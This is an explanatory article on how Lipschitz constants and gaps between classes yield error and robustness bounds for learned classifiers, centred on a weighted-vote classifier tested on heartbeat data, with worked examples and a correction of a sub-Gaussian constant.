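# Lipschitz constants and gaps between classes: what they guarantee about a learned classifier's errors and robustness

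## What are class probabilities, Lipschitz constants and gaps between classes?

A classifier is a rule that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a recorded heartbeat as "normal" or as some kind of irregular beat, or a photograph of a road sign as "stop" or "end of speed limit". Most classifiers are now learned: an algorithm picks the rule by working through examples that people have already labelled. Learned classifiers make mistakes, and much of the theory on limiting how many they make, and where, relies on assumptions about the data. One common assumption is that the probability of each class changes no faster than a known rate, called a Lipschitz constant, as the input changes. Another is that inputs of different classes are always at least a known distance apart, leaving a gap between the classes.

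In a safety-critical use such as heart monitoring, an average accuracy of 97% does little to help a clinician decide whether to trust a particular prediction. In *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026) therefore compute an error bound for each prediction, so that a person can review the doubtful ones. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add in *Lipschitz Thinking* that accuracy on a fixed set of test cases gives no guarantee about untested disturbances.

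### Class probabilities and the Bayes classifier

A classifier's input, x, is a list of numbers. A heartbeat in the data that Murali and colleagues use is a list of 187 readings, and a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers. The algorithm learns from a training sample, which is a set of inputs with their labels. The usual assumption is that these labelled inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and that future inputs will come from it too.

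The class probability p_c(x) is the true probability that an input x belongs to class c. For example, if x is the recorded trace of a heartbeat and 70% of all heartbeats with exactly that trace are normal, then p_normal(x) = 0.7. Even if nothing about the heart is random, the trace may lack the information needed to determine the class. The class probabilities at any input add up to one. A learner has to estimate them, because a training sample contains only inputs and their labels.

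Someone who knew the class probabilities could do no better, on average, than to pick the most probable class at every input. This rule is called the Bayes classifier. It still makes mistakes: where p_normal(x) = 0.7, it predicts "normal" and is wrong 30% of the time. A classifier that predicts the other class there is wrong 70% of the time, 40 percentage points more often. With two classes, disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x always raises the probability of error by |2p_1(x) − 1|, which is small where p_1(x) is near one half and large where one class clearly dominates. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) write a classifier's excess error over the Bayes classifier as the average of this increase over all inputs, counting it as zero where the two agree.

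A simple example, which Murali and colleagues use to generate artificial data, makes all of this concrete. Take two classes and a flat boundary between them, and let t be the distance of an input from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The probability of class 1 follows a logistic curve,

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt)),

where k sets the steepness. With k = 4 the probability of class 1 is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.88 at t = 0.5 and 0.98 at t = 1. The Bayes classifier answers "class 1" wherever t is positive. If inputs are spread evenly between t = −1 and t = 1, it is wrong on about 17% of them. With k = 40 the curve climbs much faster, and the same rule is wrong on only 1.7%.

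### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

Both assumptions depend on how distance between inputs is measured, and two measures are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Largest-coordinate distance is the biggest difference in any single coordinate. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new image is at a largest-coordinate distance of 0.1 from the old one but at a Euclidean distance of 2.8. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, both distances are 0.1. Murali and colleagues state their assumptions in Euclidean distance, while much of the work on altered images uses largest-coordinate distance, so figures from the two literatures cannot be compared without conversion.

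The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its value can change per unit of distance moved in its input. For class probabilities the condition reads

|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every class c and every pair of inputs x and x′,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The name comes from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a condition of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

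In the logistic example, L is the largest slope of the curve. The slope at any point is k · p_1 · (1 − p_1), which is largest where p_1 = 0.5 and equals k/4 there. So L = k/4, which gives L = 1 for the gentle curve with k = 4 and L = 10 for the steep one with k = 40. L depends only on the steepest point, so it doesn't reflect that the curve with k = 40 is almost flat over most of its length.

Any number above L also satisfies the inequality, so assuming too large a constant is still correct but less informative, while assuming too small a constant is false. The value of L also depends on the units of the input. Dividing every coordinate by ten shrinks all distances tenfold and makes L ten times as large, although the classes haven't changed. Because a probability can't change by more than one, the condition only restricts pairs of inputs closer together than 1/L. This is useful to a learner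 because it limits how much the class probability at nearby training inputs can differ from that at x, so their labels carry information about the probability at x.

### Overlapping classes and separated classes

We can draw the logistic example as dots on a line, blue for class 0 and red for class 1. With k = 4, the dots are nearly all blue on the far left and nearly all red on the far right, and the colours mix in the middle. A red dot can sit right beside a blue one. The Lipschitz condition allows this because it limits only how quickly the proportion of red dots changes along the line.

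Now suppose blue dots appear only to the left of −0.5 and red dots only to the right of 0.5. The gap, γ, is the smallest distance between possible inputs of different classes, so here γ = 1. Murali and colleagues assume that any two draws with different labels lie at least γ apart, with probability one. If some kind of input could belong to either class, a large enough sample would eventually contain two nearly identical inputs with different labels, which the gap rules out. Every class probability is therefore 0 or 1 at almost every input that can occur, and the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes.

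The empty region can have any shape. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies classes in which points within some radius of a centre are positive, points beyond a larger radius are negative, and the ring between them has probability zero.

If the class probabilities have Lipschitz constant L and labels are certain, inputs of different classes are at least 1/L apart. Going from an input of class 1 to an input of class 0 changes p_1 from 1 to 0, and the Lipschitz condition allows a change of one only over a distance of at least 1/L. A version of this argument appears in *Disambiguation of weak supervision with exponential convergence rates* (2021), a paper on learning from incomplete labels. Smoothness alone does not guarantee a gap, as the mixed dots in the middle of the logistic example show.

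Some papers describe the gap by half its width. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls data r-separated if inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart, so γ = 2r and the line of dots above has r = 0.5. The halving is convenient because balls of radius r around two inputs of different classes then never overlap. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) had earlier used "r-separated" for labelled examples whose classes are more than r apart, half the distance that the later definition requires. Whether the classes in real image collections are separated in either sense is an empirical question.

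### Three meanings of "margin"

Many papers call γ the margin, but the word has at least two other established uses in work on classifiers, and the three quantities do not share a unit.

Most learned classifiers compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. The score margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. It depends on both the model and the input, and it has the same units as the model's scores. Even an untrained network has score margins, and a model can have a large margin at an input it misclassifies.

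Statisticians use "margin" for a condition on class probabilities. Audibert and Tsybakov's version for two classes requires the share of inputs whose class probability is within s of one half, excluding those exactly at one half, to be at most C · s^α for some constants C and α. A larger α means fewer inputs near one half. In the logistic example with k = 4 and evenly spread inputs, about 10% of inputs have a class probability within 0.1 of one half and about 21% within 0.2. The share grows roughly in proportion to s, so α = 1. A learner most easily picks the wrong side for inputs near one half, so if these are rare, its excess error can fall faster as the training sample grows.

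A stricter version, the Massart condition, requires that no input has class probabilities within some fixed distance of one half. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (Yang, Shafaei and Lan, 2026) still treats these two conditions as the standard pair and proposes a third that lies between them.

The Massart condition is weaker than a gap between classes. A gap makes every class probability 0 or 1, as far from one half as possible, so the condition holds. But the condition can also hold without a gap, even when no inputs lie near the boundary. In the logistic example with k = 4, suppose we remove every input with t between −0.25 and 0.25. The remaining inputs all have class probabilities below 0.27 or above 0.73, so the Massart condition holds. There is still no gap, because red and blue dots mix on both sides of the removed region, and just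 to its right more than a quarter of the dots are blue.

### The world's Lipschitz constant and the model's

The ambiguity in "Lipschitz constant" matters more. The L in the logistic example describes the true class probabilities. It depends on the heartbeats or road signs themselves and on how people record and label them. It doesn't depend on any trained classifier, so inspecting one can't reveal it. Anyone who uses this L in a guarantee is making an assumption about the world.

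A trained model has its own Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores change with the input. The constant applies to the scores because the predicted class jumps from one value to another at the boundary, and a Lipschitz function cannot jump. As Brau and colleagues note, a "Lipschitz classifier" can therefore only mean a classifier with Lipschitz scores. Every feed-forward neural network built from standard layers other than attention has such a constant. Its value is unknown after ordinary training, but it depends on the network's weights, so an engineer can calculate an upper bound on it or choose layers that keep it below a set value.

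Suppose a model for the logistic example gives class 0 a score of zero and class 1 a score of a · t, for some positive number a. Its predictions depend only on the sign of t, so they agree with the Bayes classifier for every a. The Lipschitz constant of its scores is a, which could be 0.001 or 1,000, while that of the true class probabilities stays at L = k/4. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rescaling the scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not the predictions, so the constant alone need not reflect the shape of the decision boundary. The constant is informative only when compared with the score margin, which rescaling multiplies by the same factor.

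*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that for any classifier whose class regions are closed sets (sets that include their own edges), there are scores with Lipschitz constant 1 that yield the same predictions. The class probabilities in the data may therefore change very abruptly even when the model's constant is 1, so requiring a constant of 1 assumes nothing about the data.

### Robustness and astuteness

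An altered input is one that noise or an attacker has moved by some distance. The perturbation radius, ρ, is the largest distance an input may move. A classifier is robust at x with radius ρ if it gives every input within ρ of x the same label it gives x. Robustness measures only stability, so a classifier that labels every heartbeat "normal" is robust at every input and radius, even though it is useless for detecting abnormal heartbeats.

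Wang and colleagues therefore combined robustness with correctness in one quantity, astuteness, which is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly both as given and after any change up to a given radius. Astuteness is also called robust accuracy. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows.

The table gives the Bayes classifier's accuracy and its astuteness at ρ = 0.25 for four versions of the example. In each version, inputs are spread evenly over the part of the line from −1 to 1 where they occur.

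| Version of the example | Gap γ | Inputs with class probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Accuracy | Astuteness at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, k = 4 (L = 1) | none | 10% | 83% | 68% |
| Logistic, k = 40 (L = 10) | none | 1% | 98% | 75% |
| Logistic, k = 4, no inputs between −0.25 and 0.25 | none | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Separated, no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

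The steep curve gives a very accurate classifier that is not especially astute. A quarter of its inputs lie within 0.25 of the boundary, and an alteration of up to 0.25 can move any of them across it. The gentler curve with its middle removed gives lower accuracy because its labels remain uncertain, but alterations of this size don't reduce that accuracy.

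## How does a known Lipschitz constant bound the error of an estimated class probability?

A known Lipschitz constant L limits how far an estimated class probability can be from the true value. Murali and colleagues derive a bound for one of the simplest estimators, a weighted vote of the training examples near the input. The bound has one part from L and one from the randomness of the labels. The argument for both parts is short, but one constant in the published version is too small.

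### A weighted vote of nearby examples

The method is a form of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which two statisticians published separately in 1964 for predicting numerical quantities. To estimate p_c(x), it gives each training example x_i a weight

w_i = K(‖x − x_i‖ / λ).

The function K, known as the kernel, converts distance into influence, and λ is the bandwidth, the distance within which training examples count. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and any example farther than λ from x has weight zero. The estimate is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples of class c:

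p̂_c(x) = (total weight of the examples labelled c) / κ, where κ = w_1 + … + w_n.

The total κ is the effective sample count at x. The simplest kernel, the boxcar, gives every example within the bandwidth a weight of 1, so κ is the number of neighbours. If 70 of 100 neighbours are normal heartbeats, the estimate of p_normal is 0.7.

The paper's main experiments use the Epanechnikov kernel, K(v) = 1 − v², which gives nearer examples more influence. Suppose x has three neighbours: two normal beats at distances of 0.5 and 0.8 times the bandwidth, and an irregular beat at 0.6 times the bandwidth. Their weights are 0.75, 0.36 and 0.64, which sum to κ = 1.75, so the estimate of p_normal is (0.75 + 0.36)/1.75, or 0.63.

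Computing one estimate takes a single pass through the training data, so the time grows in proportion to the number of training points, n. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) presents an earlier classifier for robots with the same kind of error bound. That classifier has to invert an n × n matrix, so its running time grows with n³.

### Why the bias is at most Lλ

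The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. First, the neighbours are not at x, and the class probability may differ where they are. Second, each neighbour supplies only a label, which is a single random draw from the class probabilities at its position.

To separate these effects, write θ_i = w_i/κ for example i's share of the vote, and define

p̄_c(x) = θ_1 p_c(x_1) + … + θ_n p_c(x_n).

This is the value the vote would return if every neighbour came with its true class probability instead of a label. Nobody can compute it, but it splits the error into two parts that are easier to handle:

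|p̂_c(x) − p_c(x)| ≤ |p̄_c(x) − p_c(x)| + |p̂_c(x) − p̄_c(x)|.

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the sampling error.

The proof that the bias is at most Lλ takes a few lines. The shares θ_i are never negative and add up to one, so p_c(x) equals Σ θ_i p_c(x). Subtracting p̄_c(x) gives

p_c(x) − p̄_c(x) = Σ θ_i (p_c(x) − p_c(x_i)).

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Applying the Lipschitz condition to each term then gives

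|p_c(x) − p̄_c(x)| ≤ Σ θ_i |p_c(x) − p_c(x_i)| ≤ Σ θ_i L ‖x − x_i‖.

Every example with a positive share lies within λ of x, so its distance from x is at most λ. Since the shares add up to one, the sum is at most Lλ, which completes the proof.

The bias can be almost as large as the bound. In the logistic example with k = 4, L = 1 and the class probability at the boundary is 0.5. If we estimate that probability with λ = 0.2 and all the neighbours lie at t = 0.2, where the class probability is 0.69, the bias is 0.19 and the bound is 0.2. If the neighbours are spread evenly on both sides, the errors cancel and the bias is zero, but the bound is still 0.2 because it must hold in the worst case.

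The second-to-last line of the proof contains a sharper bound, L times the weighted average distance to the neighbours, which anyone with the training data can compute. It helps most when inputs have few coordinates. For evenly spread inputs and the Epanechnikov kernel, this weighted average is 0.375λ in one dimension but 0.98λ in 100, because almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

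Classical theory gives smaller figures for the bias. In Murray Rosenblatt's 1969 analysis, the bias shrinks in proportion to λ² for functions that are smooth enough, but only in the limit of very small bandwidths. Tosatto, Akrour and Peters (2020), in *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya–Watson Kernel Regression*, simulated the estimator at realistic bandwidths and found that Rosenblatt's formula often underestimated the bias, especially near the edges of the data. They derived a bound for a Gaussian kernel that holds at any bandwidth. Their bound and the proof above need the Lipschitz condition only for pairs of points that include x, so the class probability may change abruptly elsewhere without affecting the bound at x.

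More data doesn't reduce the bias term Lλ. In a follow-up, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out that a planetary rover learning which ground is safe to enter must therefore set an error tolerance larger than Lλ, however many measurements it takes. Only a smaller bandwidth reduces the bias, but it leaves fewer neighbours to estimate from.

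### The sampling error

Suppose p_normal is 0.7 at each of ten neighbours. On average seven of them will be normal beats, but five or nine would be unsurprising. Let e_i be example i's contribution to the vote (1 if its label is c, otherwise 0) minus its class probability p_c(x_i). Each e_i averages zero, and the sampling error is |Σ w_i e_i| / κ.

To limit this sum, Murali and colleagues use an inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved for learners that make repeated decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

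|Σ w_i e_i| ≤ σ √(2(1 + V) ln(√(1 + V)/δ)), where V = Σ w_i².

Here δ is a failure probability that the user picks, such as 0.05, and σ measures how widely a single label can scatter around its class probability. Because weights lie between 0 and 1, squaring them can't make them larger, so V is at most κ. If κ is above 1, then 1 + κ is less than 2κ. Making both replacements and dividing by κ gives the paper's bound on the sampling error:

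2σ √(κ ln(√(1 + κ)/δ)) / κ, for κ above 1.

Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, this falls as 1/√κ, the usual rate for an average of κ random draws. For κ of 1 or less the paper has a separate formula, but with the correct σ and δ = 0.05 it gives values above 1, which are uninformative because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. If κ = 0, there are no neighbours to estimate from. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) sets the bound to infinity in that case, for a version of the method that predicts numbers.

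Adding the two parts gives the full result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂_c(x) − p_c(x)| ≤ Lλ + 2σ √(κ ln(√(1 + κ)/δ)) / κ.

For separated classes, the paper puts 1/γ in place of L.

The known constant L affects only the bias term of the bound, Lλ. If the assumed value of L is too small, Lλ may be smaller than the actual bias, but the sampling term is still correct.

Independent sampling ensures that the labels' deviations from their class probabilities are independent of each other. This is doubtful for heartbeats, since the database in the paper's experiment has about 110,000 beats from 48 half-hour recordings, or nearly 2,300 per recording on average. If one patient's trace is unusual, hundreds of neighbours may share the same peculiarity, and κ then overstates the amount of independent evidence. The argument doesn't require a new input to resemble the training inputs. An odd heartbeat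 has few neighbours, so κ is small and the bound is wide. The argument does require the class probability at each input to stay the same.

The conditions on the kernel are easy to meet because the user picks it. Bounded weights give V ≤ κ, and finite reach keeps every example with nonzero weight within λ of x. A Gaussian kernel has infinite reach, so it gives even distant examples a little weight. The paper extends the bias bound to such kernels if no two inputs are farther apart than some known distance Φ. This adds a term equal to LΦ times the share of the total weight on examples beyond a chosen cut-off distance. According to the paper, this term can become too large to be useful in a large data set, where distant examples vastly outnumber near ones.

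### The constant σ should be 1/2

The inequality for the sampling error requires the labels to be sub-Gaussian. A random quantity X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if the average of exp(s(X − μ)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every number s. Large deviations are then roughly as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or rarer. Murali and colleagues state that σ is at most 1/4 for a label that is either 0 or 1.

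That cannot be right for a class with probability one half. When s is close to zero, the left side of the condition is approximately 1 + s² Var(X)/2 and the right side is approximately 1 + s²σ²/2, so σ² must be at least the variance of X. Marchal and Arbel (2017) also note this in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*. A label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is one half. So σ² must be at least 1/4, and σ at least 1/2.

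Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality implies that σ² = 1/4 is enough for any quantity between 0 and 1. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen show in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) that the smallest valid σ² for a fair coin is its variance, which is also 1/4. The right constant for class labels in general is therefore σ = 1/2, which makes the sampling term twice as large as with the paper's value.

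A small example confirms this. Suppose x has five neighbours with equal weight 1, the class probability is one half at all of them, and δ = 0.05. With σ = 1/4, the sampling bound is 0.44. All five labels agree with probability 1/16, which makes the estimate 0 or 1 and the sampling error 0.5. The bound therefore fails 6.25% of the time, more than the allowed 5%. With σ = 1/2, the bound is 0.88 and doesn't fail.

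The likeliest explanation is a confusion of σ with σ². The paper cites Buldygin and Moskvichova (2013), in *The sub-Gaussian norm of a binary random variable*, who found the exact constant for every p. As Arbel and colleagues report it, their formula is

σ² = (1/2 − p) / ln(1/p − 1),

which approaches 1/4 as p approaches one half. Baumann and Schön had already given 1/4 as the limit for σ, and elsewhere in the same derivation they use this formula for σ when it belongs to σ². According to the formula, σ = 1/4 is enough only for class probabilities below about 0.0003 or above about 0.9997. At p = 0.1 the smallest valid σ is 0.43, so even fairly lopsided classes need almost the full 1/2.

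The slip doesn't affect the structure of the argument or the bias bound. It also doesn't affect the versions for predicting numbers, because there σ describes measurement noise and the user supplies it.

### How large is the bound in practice?

For their artificial data with overlapping classes, Murali and colleagues use L = 0.15 and λ = 0.2, so the bias is at most 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. For an input with κ = 100, with δ = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the sampling term is √(ln(√101/0.05)/100) = √(5.30/100) = 0.23. The two terms add up to 0.26, so an estimate of 0.8 means that the class probability is at least 0.54.

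The interval p̂ ± 0.26 is honest, meaning it keeps its stated coverage for every function the assumptions allow. In this example, nearly all of its width comes from the labels. The table shows how the figures change with κ when everything else is fixed.

| Effective sample count κ | Sampling term, σ = 1/4 | Sampling term, σ = 1/2 | Total bound, σ = 1/2 | Total bound with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
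| 10 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.044 |

The sampling term doesn't fall to the level of the bias, 0.03, until κ is about 8,300.

The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler. For a fixed set of independent examples, it limits the sampling error to √(ln(2/δ)/(2κ)), which is 0.14 at κ = 100 instead of 0.23. The inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives a wider interval because it lets a learner choose what to measure next based on earlier results, and it holds at every step simultaneously. A robot exploring its surroundings needs this, but users of a classifier that works from a fixed archive of heartbeats could use the narrower interval without any further assumption.

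### When does the bound settle which class is most probable?

Call the total bound ε. With two classes, the estimates add up to one and so do the true probabilities, so class 1 is certainly the more probable if p̂_1 is above 1/2 + ε. If ε = 0.26, p̂_1 has to exceed 0.76 to guarantee this.

With more than two classes, if all the intervals are right, class a is the most probable when its estimate exceeds every other estimate by more than 2ε, because the intervals then don't overlap. Its lower bound p̂_a − ε doesn't have to be above one half. But the probability 1 − δ applies to the interval for one class at one input, and this comparison needs all of them to be right at once. The standard solution is to divide δ by the number of classes. For five classes in the same example, this raises ε from 0.26 to 0.29. Estimates of 0.75 for one class and 0.15 for the runner-up are then enough to identify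 the most probable class, since they differ by 0.60 and 2ε is 0.59, even though the lower end of the leading interval is only 0.46.

The same division works for many inputs. Baumann and colleagues put the number of inputs inside the logarithm, where it has a limited effect. Covering all five classes at each of 21,892 inputs, the size of the heartbeat test set, would raise the sampling term at κ = 100 from 0.23 to 0.41. Without the division, each interval still has its 95% guarantee, but some will probably be wrong.

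Knowing the most probable class doesn't make the label certain. If the estimated probability of that class is 0.8 and the interval's lower limit is 0.54, the prediction could still be wrong up to 46% of the time at that input. Someone who needs a reliable label can require the lower limit to be higher.

Baumann and Schön do this in a simulation of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The weight on the rod may have changed, and the controller has only a noisy measurement to identify it. The controller uses the classifier's answer if the lower limit on the probability is above 0.8, and otherwise runs a separate experiment to identify the weight. The rod never fell in 1,000 trials, while it fell 55 times with a controller that ignored the weights. This shows the value of acting differently when an interval is wide. The trials are a weak test of the interval itself,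 which is calculated with the wrong σ, because the fallback experiment also protected the rod.

### How much data does a smaller error take?

A small bandwidth reduces the bias and increases the sampling error. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates and are spread fairly evenly. The number within λ of x is then proportional to n λ^d, since the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

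Lλ + 1/√(n λ^d).

The best λ makes the two terms about equal. Setting Lλ = 1/√(n λ^d) and solving for λ gives λ = (L²n)^(−1/(d+2)). Putting this back into Lλ gives the size of the error:

L^(d/(d+2)) · n^(−1/(d+2)).

To halve the error for a given L, n must grow by a factor of 2^(d+2). Halving the bias means halving the bandwidth, which shrinks the neighbourhood's volume by a factor of 2^d. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many neighbours within that smaller volume. This means 8 times the data with one coordinate, 16 times with two, and 4,096 times with ten. With the 100 readings per beat in the heartbeat experiment, the factor is about 5 × 10³⁰.

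L also affects the error bound more in higher dimensions. Assuming an L twice as large as necessary raises the bound by 26% when d = 1 and by 97% when d = 100.

No other estimator can improve the exponent in general. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that n^(−1/(d+2)) is the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions under roughly Gaussian noise. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, obtain rates consistent with Stone's for a different method that also uses a known L. Each measurement, together with L, gives an upper and a lower bound on the function at x, and the method returns the midpoint between the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound. It is unsuited to raw class labels, which violate its assumption of symmetric noise. Wherever both labels occur near x, the smallest upper bound is close to 0 and the largest lower bound is close to 1, so the method returns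 about one half whatever the true proportion. A weighted vote recovers the proportion because it averages the labels.

Faster rates are possible if the class probability has a simpler structure. *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator* (Conn and Li, 2017) studies functions that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates. If the kernel can have a different bandwidth in each direction, and the bandwidths are chosen by cross-validation (testing on held-out data), the rate depends on the number of those sums and not on d.

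The bound for a particular input contains κ, which anyone can compute from the data, rather than d. If heartbeats occupy a small part of the 100-dimensional space, they will have many more close neighbours than evenly spread inputs would, so the bound will be tighter.

### The heartbeat experiment

Murali and colleagues tested the method on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database, a standard collection of annotated heart recordings. They trained on 87,554 beats and tested on 21,892, using the first 100 of the 187 readings in each. The beats fall into five classes, and normal beats greatly outnumber the others. They set L to 0.05 and λ to 0.75, so the bias is at most Lλ = 0.0375.

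The weighted vote classified 96.2% of the test beats correctly. A localized variant, which counts only a fixed number k of nearest neighbours, reached 97.8%, and logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, reached 91.0%. Several published neural networks exceed 99% accuracy on this database, but without bounds on the error of individual predictions. Baumann and Schön's classifier has such bounds but was too slow for the full training set. The new method was over 500 times faster with all 87,554 training beats than theirs was with 10,000.

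When the training set grew from 1,000 beats to 87,554, the share of misclassified beats fell from 13.6% to 3.8%. The rate for 100 evenly filled dimensions implies that the error in the estimated probabilities should fall by about 4%. That rate would be a poor guide to these accuracies because heartbeats do not fill the space evenly, and a classifier only has to put the right class first, even if its probabilities are rather inaccurate.

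The test beats were then ranked by uncertainty, and the most uncertain 10% contained roughly 40% of the wrong predictions. The ordinary weighted vote made about 830 errors in total, so a clinician who reviewed those 2,189 beats would find some 330 errors, or about one in every seven beats reviewed. About 2.5% of the predictions for the remaining beats would still be wrong. Reviewing the most uncertain beats is much better than reviewing the same number at random, which would find only a tenth of the errors, but it would still miss most of them.

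A stricter test counts a prediction as a failure if its interval extends below one half, even when the label is correct. On that measure, accuracy falls from 96.2% to 84%, so about 12% of the beats were labelled correctly but had intervals that extended below one half. The failures were disproportionately in the rarer classes, where beats have fewer neighbours with the same label.

The correct σ would probably lower that 84%. When all of a beat's neighbours agree, the estimate is 1, and the interval stays above one half once κ reaches about 4.5 with σ = 1/4, or about 21 with σ = 1/2. If the published intervals use the paper's own constant, every such beat with κ between these two values would change from confirmed to inconclusive. The classification accuracies of 96.2% and 97.8% do not depend on σ.

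In the more accurate localized variant, κ can't exceed k, however large the training set, because no weight exceeds 1. A separate experiment with two kinds of road sign used k = 20, L = 0.05 and λ = 7.5. With these values, the sampling term is at least 0.47 and the bias adds 0.375. The total is above 0.8, so even a unanimous vote can't show which sign is more probable.

For the heartbeats, the bias term is small only because L is small, and the authors estimated L from the data by a rule of thumb. A constant of 0.05 is a strong assumption about these inputs. If every reading lies between 0 and 1, two lists of 100 readings are at most 10 apart, so a class probability could differ by at most 0.5 between any two beats. If some beat has a 98% probability of being normal, then every possible beat, however irregular, would have at least a 48% probability of being normal.

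## What does a gap between the classes add to the error bound?

For separated classes, Murali and colleagues keep the bound on the estimated class probability and replace L with 1/γ. The replacement is valid but uses little of what the gap implies. If the bandwidth is smaller than the gap, a weighted vote gives exactly the right class probability wherever at least one training example lies within the bandwidth. Errors then come only from inputs with no training example that close, and how common those inputs are depends on how much space the data occupy.

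### How a gap gives a Lipschitz constant

With a gap, the class probability p_c is 0 or 1 at every possible input, meaning every input that can occur. No possible inputs lie between the classes, so p_c has no fixed values there and we can fill in whatever is convenient. Murali and colleagues fill them in with the function

f(x) = min{1, (distance from x to the nearest possible input of another class) / γ}.

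If x is a possible input of another class, that distance is zero and f(x) = 0. If x is a possible input of class c, every input of another class is at least γ away, so f(x) = 1. So f agrees with p_c wherever inputs occur. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/γ, because moving x changes its distance to a fixed set by at most the length of the move, and the cap at 1 cannot increase the constant.

In the separated line of dots, where γ = 1, the function f for red is 0 up to t = −0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at t = 0.5. Its value of one half at t = 0 is not a probability, since no dots appear there.

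The proof that the bias is at most Lλ still works if we replace p_c with f and L with 1/γ, so the bias is at most λ/γ. This bound holds only for possible inputs. An altered input can land inside the gap, where we chose the values of f only to make the proof work.

### The bound λ/γ is either unnecessary or uninformative

Suppose the bandwidth in the line of dots is λ = 0.5. The bound allows a bias of up to 0.5, but every training dot within 0.5 of a possible red dot is red, so all the votes go to red, the estimate is exactly 1, and the bias is zero. The same is true for any λ below γ. The sampling error is also zero, because the labels near a possible input aren't random.

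If λ is at least γ, the bound is at least 1 and therefore trivial. No bandwidth makes λ/γ an improvement on what follows directly from the gap.

The bound is loose because the Lipschitz condition with constant 1/γ is much weaker than the gap. The Lipschitz condition allows a class probability of one half at a possible input, which the gap rules out, so any bound derived from the Lipschitz condition has to cover that case.

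In their experiments on separated data, Murali and colleagues set γ to 6.67 and λ to 0.2, so the bias is at most 0.03. With κ = 100 and the correct σ, the sampling term adds 0.23. If the gap really is 6.67, the actual error is zero, even with a single neighbour. The bandwidth λ could then be 33 times larger without introducing any error, and more inputs would have a neighbour. The usual trade-off between bias and sampling error disappears for every bandwidth below the gap.

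Someone who knew γ for certain could therefore check each prediction. If the nearest training heartbeat is closer than γ, the new beat has the same label, with no failure probability δ. If no training heartbeat is that close, the gap gives no guarantee for the new beat.

### How often does an input have no neighbour?

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example. It needs neither a bandwidth nor the value of γ, so it is convenient for working out the effect of a gap.

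We can divide the region where inputs occur into N non-overlapping cells, each with a diameter (the largest distance between two of its points) below γ. All possible inputs in one cell then have the same label. If a new input x falls in a cell that contains a training example, the training example nearest to x is less than γ away, perhaps in a neighbouring cell, so it has the right label. The rule can only be wrong if the cell of x contains no training example.

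Let p_i be the probability that an input falls in cell i. The chance that x falls there and all n training examples miss it is

p_i (1 − p_i)^n ≤ p_i e^(−n p_i).

The right-hand side is small for a common cell, which almost certainly contains an example, and also for a very rare cell, which x is unlikely to hit. It is largest at p_i = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up the N cells gives

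expected probability of error ≤ N/(en).

"Expected" here means averaged over possible training samples. *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024) uses the same calculation for empty cells but assumes smoothness instead of a gap.

For inputs in the unit square and γ = 0.1, 15 × 15 = 225 square cells are enough, because cells with sides of 1/15 have a diagonal of 0.094. The expected error is then at most 83/n, so about 8,300 examples bring the bound down to 1%. In a ten-dimensional cube, a cell's diagonal is √10 times its side, so each side of the cube has to be cut into 32 parts. That makes 32^10, or about 10^15, cells, and the bound doesn't reach 1% until n is about 4 × 10^16.

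Only cells that can contain data count toward the error bound. If ten-dimensional inputs all lie on a flat unit square inside the cube, 225 cells are again enough, and the nearest-neighbour rule benefits without needing the square's location.

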